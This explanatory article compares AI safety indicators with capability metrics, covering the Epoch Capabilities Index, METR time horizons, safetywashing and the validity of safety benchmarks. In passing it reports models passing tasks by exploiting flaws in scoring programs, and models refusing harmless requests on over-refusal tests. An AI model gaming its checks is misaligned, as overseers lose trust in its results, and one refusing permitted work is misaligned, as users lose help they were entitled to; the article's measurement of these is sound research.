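# Comparing AI safety indicators with AI capability metrics

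## What is being compared when safety indicators are set beside capability metrics?

AI safety is the branch of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. AI capability is how well these systems perform tasks. Researchers, companies and governments try to measure both. They usually measure capability with a capability metric, which is a score for how well a system does some kind of work. Examples include the share of programming problems it solves, its place on a summary scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate). Safety indicators are more varied. Some are also test scores, but many others measure staff, money or papers, or how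 well researchers can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, a line of research called interpretability. These others are safety-adjacent indicators, which relate to safety work but do not themselves measure how safe any system is.

People compare safety indicators with capability metrics to find out whether safety is keeping up. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) partly to drive investment in safety research, so that it keeps pace with capabilities. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) describes evaluators under pressure from both the speed of AI development and the soaring cost of computing power. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that tests of responsible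 AI are multiplying but not keeping up with AI's advances and deployment. These sources address different questions. The Singapore Consensus is concerned with investment, the Axios article with the capacity of testers, and the AI Index with whether the tests exist and whether developers report them.

### Three readings of "keeping up"

The simplest comparison is between the effort that goes into making AI safer and the effort that goes into making it more capable, measured in staff, money or computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to pace AI development, treats computing power in this way. A developer can use its chips to serve customers, advance the frontier or do safety research, and a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. The main advantage of this comparison is a common unit, since chips can be counted the same way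 whichever team uses them. But it doesn't measure results. A company could double the share of chips that goes to safety and learn nothing useful with it, and knowing the share doesn't tell us how much would be enough.

Others compare the results of safety research with those of capabilities research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether safety research will keep pace as AI systems take over more of the work in both fields. They propose that companies compare how well AI systems do at tasks typical of each field, and survey safety teams and other teams on how much AI speeds up their work. They find little data on whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and the rest. Existing evaluations also mostly cover software engineering, so somebody would have to write more tests for safety tasks such as interpretability or red-teaming (attacking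 a system on purpose to find its weak points). A more basic problem is deciding when the two fields have made equal progress. A better training method shows up in a benchmark score, but there is no obvious way to decide how large a gain in that score would equal the discovery that a monitoring technique misses one attack in five.

Most people outside the field are probably asking whether the systems are safe enough, given what they can now do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes the question this way in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory whose graphs sketch his intuitions. He thinks that models have become better aligned with their developers' intentions as they have become more capable, across several measures, but that the improvement still falls short of what the higher stakes of the new capabilities require. Alignment can improve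 and still fall further behind what is needed. Suppose that a model botches one task in 1,000 and its successor one in 2,000. If users give the successor ten times as many tasks, the number of botched tasks rises fivefold, and the harm rises further if the tasks matter more.

Settling the matter in this form requires a figure for how much safety the new abilities require, which is partly a matter of judgement. Chan and colleagues face the same problem with the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, because companies, regulators and the public may disagree about how much oversight is worth its drawbacks. The paper therefore focuses on changes in the need rather than its absolute level.

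The three readings can give different answers about the same company in the same year. It might triple its safety staff, publish more safety results than ever, and release systems whose risks have outgrown its safeguards. Even careful writers switch between readings without saying so. In its executive summary, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research investment to keep pace with capabilities, which compares effort with the abilities of finished systems. A few pages later, it warns that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage risks.

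### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a chain used in evaluating public programmes, which runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes and impacts. Inputs are the money, people, materials, institutions, technology and information that go into the work. Outputs are what the work directly produces. In a separate set of working definitions for government budgeting, the OECD describes outcomes as the effects of outputs on society, and adds that governments do not usually control them completely. In a vaccination campaign, nurses and money are inputs, doses given are outputs, and the change in measles cases is the outcome, which also depends on who travels in from elsewhere.

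The common AI indicators fall into place along the same chain:

| Stage | Safety side | Capability side |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Safety researchers, safety budgets, computing power for safety research | Capability researchers, their budgets, computing power for training and experiments |
| Outputs | Safety papers, interpretability scores, new safeguards | Capability papers, new training methods, savings in the computing power needed for a given score |
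| Finished systems and their effects | Failure rates in tests, incidents in use | Benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue |

Interpretability scores belong among the outputs because they grade researchers' tools for explaining a model. The model's conduct is a separate matter.

A comparison along a row at least compares like with like, but many popular comparisons cut across both rows and columns. Someone who puts a count of safety researchers next to a benchmark score is comparing the effort of one field with the product of another, and the growth rates of the two have no common meaning. The result depends on which test the writer picked. If safety staff grew by 20% over a year in which the best score on some test doubled, from 40% to 80%, capability would appear to be growing five times as fast as safety. But the same two models might have scored 2% and 20% on a harder test, a tenfold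 rise, or 90% and 96% on an easier one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* avoids this problem by treating computing power and capability as separate quantities. Computing power is a resource that developers divide among uses, while capability is an index that runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

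Inputs have become harder to interpret now that AI systems do part of the research. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number of researchers at frontier companies. They take a fall in that number as a sign that AI systems are doing more of the work, and as a possible loss of people able to oversee those systems. A shrinking team might therefore be producing more research with less scrutiny.

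Incident counts are an obvious way to measure outcomes directly, and they are rising. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each submission, which improves the records, but they add cases slowly, and coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its six-month average had reached 326 incidents a month by January 2026, compared with about 30 a month in the hand-edited database during 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, but neither is adjusted for how much people use AI, so a 55% rise is compatible with the average use having become either safer or more dangerous.

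### Benchmarks, proxies, correlation and construct validity

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. One example is a set of a thousand school mathematics problems with an answer key, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. Smoke alarm sales are a proxy for how well households are protected against fire, but a poor one if people leave out the batteries. Safety-adjacent indicators are all proxies. According to the OECD glossary, any indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation even when it has been assessed accurately.

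Correlation is a measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Researchers who study AI benchmarks often use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two tests place the models. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, then four of the differences have size 1 and the other is 0. The sum of squares is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For a sense of scale, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance tests that set out to measure similar things. A correlation leaves open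 why two tests agree. It also contains nothing about speed: the figure would still be 0.8 if all five models had improved enormously on one test and hardly at all on the other, so long as their order stayed the same.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, uses intelligence as an example. A model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

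Desai and colleagues give a real example in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, they found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

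### Differential safety progress

The BBQ case is one example of how safety scores can depend partly on general capability. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could also do more damage in malicious hands. Some safety scores will therefore rise simply because models are getting better at most things. Ren and colleagues use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise the safety of AI systems more than their other attributes. They contrast AI with ordinary computing, where it is easier to tell a gain in speed from a gain in security.

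In simplified form, differential progress is ΔS − bΔC, where ΔS is the change in a safety score between two generations of model, ΔC is the change in capability, and *b* is the number of safety points that have usually come with each point of capability. If the safety score rises by 15 points, capability rises by 6, and *b* is 2, then 12 of the 15 points were to be expected from the capability gain and 3 are differential. The result depends on *b*, which is hard to estimate. The companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety work, in which case *b* includes some of the effect of that work and the subtraction removes it.

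Funders can use such a figure to avoid paying for improvements that would have happened anyway. According to Chan and colleagues, companies may need to decide whether to invest more in safety research and whether human review is keeping pace with what AI systems produce. Governments may need to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. The order in which abilities and safeguards arrive matters to all of them, because a dangerous ability may appear before the safeguard against it. Without such a measure, a company can also present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

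The rest of the improvement also counts. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system cares whether the system is safe, and has no reason to care whether the safety came from a safety team or a larger model. The differential figure is the right one for deciding where the next grant should go, but whether to release a system depends on its total safety, weighed against the risk that its abilities create.

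### Faults on the capability side

Capability metrics have measurement problems too, so they are not a reliable standard for judging safety indicators. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and calls for better practice in establishing what benchmarks measure. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and found problems in both groups. Scores on safety benchmarks that share a label often correlate only weakly, though the researchers caution that this need not mean the benchmarks are badly constructed, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions. Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests correlate with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Chan and colleagues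 add the familiar problems that test questions leak into training data, results vary with the set-up, and tests no longer separate models that have reached the top scores.

Developers use the same capability metrics more consistently than the same safety metrics. Stanford HAI compared the published results of seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers reported scores on the same few capability benchmarks. In the matching table for safety and responsible AI, most of the cells were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests. Stanford HAI adds that developers do test for safety internally, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

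The issue is whether safety indicators and capability metrics can be compared, which does not require either to be perfect. A flawed benchmark can still support the claim that one model is stronger than another at the tasks it contains, provided that both models took the same test under the same conditions. An exact census of safety researchers would be a better measurement than many benchmarks, but it would still be a count of people, which does not correspond to any point on a benchmark's scale.

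## How is AI capability put on a single scale?

Scores on different benchmarks don't share a common scale. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model GPT-5 mini scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Epoch AI also estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate (the best models all reach the top scores) within one to three years, so tracking progress over a longer period requires combining several of them.

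The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI capability on a single scale using a statistical method borrowed from school examinations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time skilled people need to do the tasks it gives those systems.

### The formula behind the ECI

Item response theory is a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simple form of it to AI models. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

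score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units, and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% for models far above that level and 0% for models far below it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula for the current index, with estimates for two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its expected score is therefore σ(4.6 × 0.21), or 72%, on ARC-AGI and σ(4.6 × 0.08), or 59%, on WeirdML. A model with an ECI of 140 should get about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39%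 on WeirdML.

The slope therefore determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar capability but saturates sooner.

Ho and colleagues used software to estimate the difficulties, capabilities and slopes together from the benchmark scores. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty on extreme values. In the result, a benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. These two ratings depend on each other, but the data constrain them because each model's single value of *C* must account for its scores on every benchmark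 it took.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A was tested only on X and scored 50%, while Model B was tested only on Y and scored 73%. These results don't show which model is better, since Y might be far easier than X.

A third model that took both tests links them. Suppose it scored 73% on X and 50% on Y. Since 73% is σ(1) and the slope is 0.1, the third model is 10 points above the difficulty of X. Its 50% on Y puts it level with the difficulty of Y, so Y is 10 points harder than X. Model A is level with X and Model B is 10 points above Y, so B is 20 points above A. B's expected score on X, which it never took, is σ(0.1 × 20), or 88%.

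With real data the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs benchmarks with many models in common. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The current index also requires at least four of a model's scores to be between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about ability.

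### What the numbers on the scale mean

The researchers must choose a zero and a unit for the scale, because the formula does not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference *C* − *D* the same, and so every predicted score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same.

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests everyday common sense, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI anchors the ECI to two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios between scores are meaningless on both scales because the zero points are arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On the WinoGrande scale, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a difference of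 46%. On the ECI, the difference is 15%.

Differences between ECI scores are easier to interpret than the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a yardstick, and by that measure o1-mini was about half a jump above GPT-4. That fraction stays the same if the scale's zero or unit changes. Differences also correspond to specific changes in expected benchmark performance. Five extra ECI points multiply the expected odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and by 1.5 on WeirdML, whatever the model's starting score.

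Epoch AI also treats the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability* disputes this. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, and a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as one from 85 to 100. The objection is correct, because one could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, change the S-curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Equal steps on the old scale would then no longer be equal on the new one, but the order of the models would not change. The objection therefore has little bearing on claims that one model is stronger than another, but it weakens claims that progress has sped up.

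### The latest values

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* two days later. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra now matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI but is three points behind it on an index from another firm, Artificial Analysis, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

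Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fable 5.2's record score is five points above GPT-6 Astra's, which is only about four months of progress at that rate. Fable 5.2 is above the trend line, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

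Small gaps between models may be noise. In November, Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model rather than a single best fit. GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Switching methods changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Epoch AI fixes the scores of the two anchor models, so they have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them.

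### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can capture everything a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and it mostly did. R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for work that combines text with other media. A specialised model can therefore have a low ECI but excel in its own field.

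Some errors come from the data. Developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch AI, according to its *FAQ*, counters with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the leaders. The new method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives erratic ones less weight. This doesn't help if most developers have trained on the same test, because the inflated scores would then agree with one another.

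A high ECI also does not guarantee that a model can do a job. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) ran such a test with the two models at the top of the index and four others, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

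### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that people already understand. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

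P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The important change is that the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch, whereas the ECI infers it from the scores of other models.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and β is 0.6. Its expected success rate is then 88% on tasks that take a person one hour, 80% on two-hour tasks, 50% on ten-hour tasks and 23% on forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The headline claim that an AI "can do ten hours of work" usually refers to the 50% horizon, at which the model fails half the time. The hours measure how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish far sooner.

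Since hours have a true zero, ratios between horizons are meaningful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. On these figures, which predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, GPT-5 could handle tasks about 61 times as long. This doesn't make it 61 times as capable, because nobody has shown that a two-day task demands twice the ability of a one-day task.

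Estimated capability and METR's time horizon broadly agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest and found an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. On the fitted line, each equal increase in capability corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by the same factor. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the pace in METR's chart.

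METR extended the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

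### Where the time horizon breaks down

The measure needs tasks that the model fails. If a model completes almost everything in the set, its success rate would drop to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the set, so researchers have to extend the curve to lengths where they have little or no data. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because one attempt at a month-long task takes a skilled person a month, so longer horizons are likely to rely more on estimates of task length.

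Cheating can distort a model's time horizon even more. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and counting such attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that equals a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the results robust, and they seem too uncertain to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against a close rival.

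The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the set. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the horizon is still a sound way to compare models on clear-cut tasks, but a poor predictor of how long a real job people can delegate to an AI.

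### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Individual benchmarks can fail too, including popular ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. The benchmark was for a time a standard measure of programming ability, and AI developers competed for the top score.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

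Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so the percentage could be too low or too high, and no simple correction would show which. An earlier result had also pointed to problems. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores alone, R² was negative, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, and the following month Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a wider programme of benchmark audits. In a later batch of eight reviews, one benchmark was rated "Verified" and three "Flawed", and there was too little information to judge the other four. Eight reviews are a small sample, so the overall share of bad benchmarks may well be lower. Still, an index that draws on dozens of tests can drop a bad one and refit the rest, which is a good reason to prefer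 it to any single score.

### Why a common scale is feasible for capability

Despite these faults, researchers can build a usable scale, largely because they measure tasks with checkable results. A mathematics problem has an answer and a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so different people scoring the same attempt usually agree. When a scoring rule is wrong, as in SWE-bench Verified, an auditor can find the error by checking correct solutions against it. Automatic scoring also makes it practical to run many models on the same tests, which provides the overlap that item response theory needs.

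Overlap is of little use unless the scores also move together. Models that do well on one capability benchmark do tend to do well on others, a pattern that is much weaker among safety benchmarks. If skills in mathematics, programming and general knowledge were unrelated, the software would still produce a value of *C* for each model, but that value would predict the model's scores badly. The pattern may reflect one underlying ability, or developers with more computing power and better data may improve many separate skills at once. *C* can summarise the scores in either case, as long as the skills keep rising together.

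Models may perform less well on tasks that a computer can't check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers graded them and found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. A scale built mostly from such tasks will overstate how well models do work that depends on judgement.

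## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability?

If a safety score rises only because models are becoming more capable in general, the rise is weak evidence that safety is keeping up. Ren and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem in 2024. They checked whether common safety benchmarks, from tests of moral knowledge to tests of resistance to attack, rank models in much the same order as general capability does, and found that around half do.

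### How the capabilities correlation works

To give each model a capability score, Ren and colleagues first collected results on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the score.

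They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, the result is close to a weighted average. Among 26 chat models (models trained to converse), it accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the scores. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Unlike the ECI, this method needs every model to have taken every test.

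The capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between these capability scores and the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, where 100% means the two rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treat anything below 40% as low. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high tracks general capability about as closely as one capability benchmark tracks another.

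| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
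| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Failing questions on hazardous biology | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues also replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models. The results were similar at the top of the table, with 81.6% for ETHICS and 79.8% for MT-Bench. A developer could therefore expect to score higher on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety.

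ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to follow capability than tests of behaviour. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and their results on robustness show why. Researchers use the term "adversarial robustness" for both performance on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, and resistance to an attack that makes small changes to an image's pixels. The first has a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary classification accuracy, and the second has a correlation of −41.8%.

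The correlation of −87.5% means that more capable models tend to look less safe on the WMDP biosecurity test, not that the score is independent of capability. Capability predicts a model's place on this test slightly better than its place on ETHICS, but in the opposite direction. A developer can't use such a test to pass off a larger model as safer, but a weak model can look safe simply because it knows little biology. Desai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, and in their runs Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. A good safety score may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it declines to give them, and a clever attacker might get past the refusals.

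A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a capabilities correlation of about zero, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

### Calibration as a worked example

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer.

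One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is the share of answers given with that confidence that turn out correct, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first part is calibration error. The second, called refinement, doesn't contain the confidence *c*, and it shrinks as accuracy rises for a model that is right more than half the time.

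Suppose Model A answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, so its Brier score is just its refinement term, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B answers 90% correctly but assigns 99% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is (0.90 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.008 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of about 0.10. Model B is overconfident but gets a much better (lower) score because it answers more questions correctly.

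The alternative is root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the first part alone. It is 0 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B, which ranks them correctly. Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. Across image models, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

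The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration techniques on one model, since the model's accuracy stays roughly fixed. It is misleading for comparing different models, whose accuracy can differ. This is simple to fix because the formula shows exactly which part to remove, but few safety benchmarks can be separated so cleanly into safety and capability.

### Safetywashing

A company is safetywashing when it announces a better Brier score as a safety advance but its new model is simply more accurate, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. A benchmark is most open to safetywashing when it has a high capabilities correlation and its scores also rise steeply with capability, because a company has little to advertise if strong models score barely higher than weak ones.

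Ren and colleagues describe several ways capability research comes to be labeled as safety research. Companies want to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are paying attention. Researchers have a reason to use the label if a funder pays for safety work. People also tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, even when the same paper from another team would be considered capability research.

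Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't reliably prevent capability results from being reported as safety results. BBQ, a social bias test, has one set of questions whose passages lack the information needed to answer and another whose passages supply it. The creators included the second set as a comparison for the first. Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 76.8% for the second set, which is unsurprising because it is in effect a reading test. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as a safety metric.

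They therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also publish its capabilities correlation. This rule is sensible, and easy to follow for benchmarks that a computer can score. But the correlation needs to be updated, because new training methods can change how closely a safety property follows capability.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

A benchmark's scores could be unrelated to general capability and still fail to measure the kind of safety in its title. One way to check is to compare them with scores on other tests. Since the 1950s, psychologists have checked for convergent validity (tests of one concept should agree with each other) and discriminant validity (they should agree less with tests of other concepts). Desai and colleagues applied this approach to their 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best models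 scored barely higher than middling ones, and another four on which formatting appeared to distort the rankings, which left 48.

They gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal", and calculated the correlation between every pair. Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated fairly consistently. The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower. Correlations were often close to zero or negative among tests of refusal, bias and safety detection (judging whether a piece of text is safe). The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.38 for models released since October 2024 and 0.21 for older ones, so early chatbots alone do not explain it.

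Models that do better on refusal tests tend to do worse on over-refusal tests. Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it also turns down harmless ones. The average correlation between the two was −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. A developer can raise a model's refusal score by making it more cautious about everything, so a company that reports only refusal results leaves out how often its model turns down harmless requests.

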